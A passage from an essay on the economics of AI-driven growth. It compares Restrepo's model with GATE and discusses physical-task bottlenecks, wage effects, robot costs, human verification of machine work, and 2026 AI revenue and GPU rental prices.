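Output grows more steadily in Restrepo's model than in GATE because he takes the growth of compute as given. Without scientific progress, output grows exactly as fast as compute. If AI also does research, growth is higher by a constant multiple that depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but it explodes only if compute does. In GATE, higher output pays for more chips and more research, which raise output again. The disagreement depends more on whether factories and power stations could keep up with that spending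 than on the details of either production function.

### Physical work and checking

Both models assume that AI can eventually do physical work. Restrepo supposes that computers can control whatever machinery they need, and counts the energy required together with the compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption. If no amount of compute can automate even one essential physical task, human labour remains necessary. The same is true if compute is limited and automating such a task would take a very large amount of it.

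A single group of tasks left to people can reverse the prediction for wages. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, if people do only the last 10% of tasks, all of them physical, they receive all the income that goes to labour, because machine labour is unlimited in the other tasks. Their pay rises 20-fold even before firms add any buildings or equipment. If robots then take over the last 10% too, pay falls to the price of replicating the workers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios diverge for the same reason, depending on whether there is a hardest task.

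Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043, assuming that the AI to control them exists and is cheap to run. In one way they imagine of meeting the $25-per-hour limit, the robot's body, the AI's training and running the AI each cost about $8 per hour. At that price, a robot that worked 6,000 hours per year for five years could cost up to $240,000, including repairs. That budget would cover quite an expensive machine, so dexterity and reliability may be harder to achieve than the price.

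People may also have to check what machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that human verification limits growth more than the cost of automation does. Unchecked work can look useful while doing damage that shows up later. If every ten hours of machine work needs one hour of human checking, the economy can't use more than ten hours of machine work per hour of human labour, whatever chips cost. This would slow growth a great deal, but only while AI can't reliably check the work itself.

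### Adoption in 2026

Firms have begun paying for AI on a large scale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would exceed world output in about two years, so growth has to slow soon.

The article also links a 40% rise in H100 rental prices to the surge in demand. According to SemiAnalysis' price table, providers had no H100s left to rent on demand from February to April 2026. This resembles Restrepo's smooth path, in which a shortage of chips holds back work that AI can already do. The price rise also contradicts the assumption that a given amount of compute only gets cheaper.

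These sums are tiny compared with the economy's total wage bill. At average world pay of about $20,000 per year, $25 billion would pay 1.25 million people for a year, or one worker in 2,900. Other companies sell AI too, but even ten times that amount would pay well under 1% of the workforce.

Revenue also measures what customers spend, which may be quite different from what they gain. A software company that produces code twice as fast may sell no more software if its customers don't want more, or if testing takes as long as before. Even if customers produced an extra $3 for every $1 they paid Anthropic, that would add only $75 billion, or 0.07% of world output, which is too small to notice in statistics on global growth, whereas growth of 23% in 2027 would be obvious.
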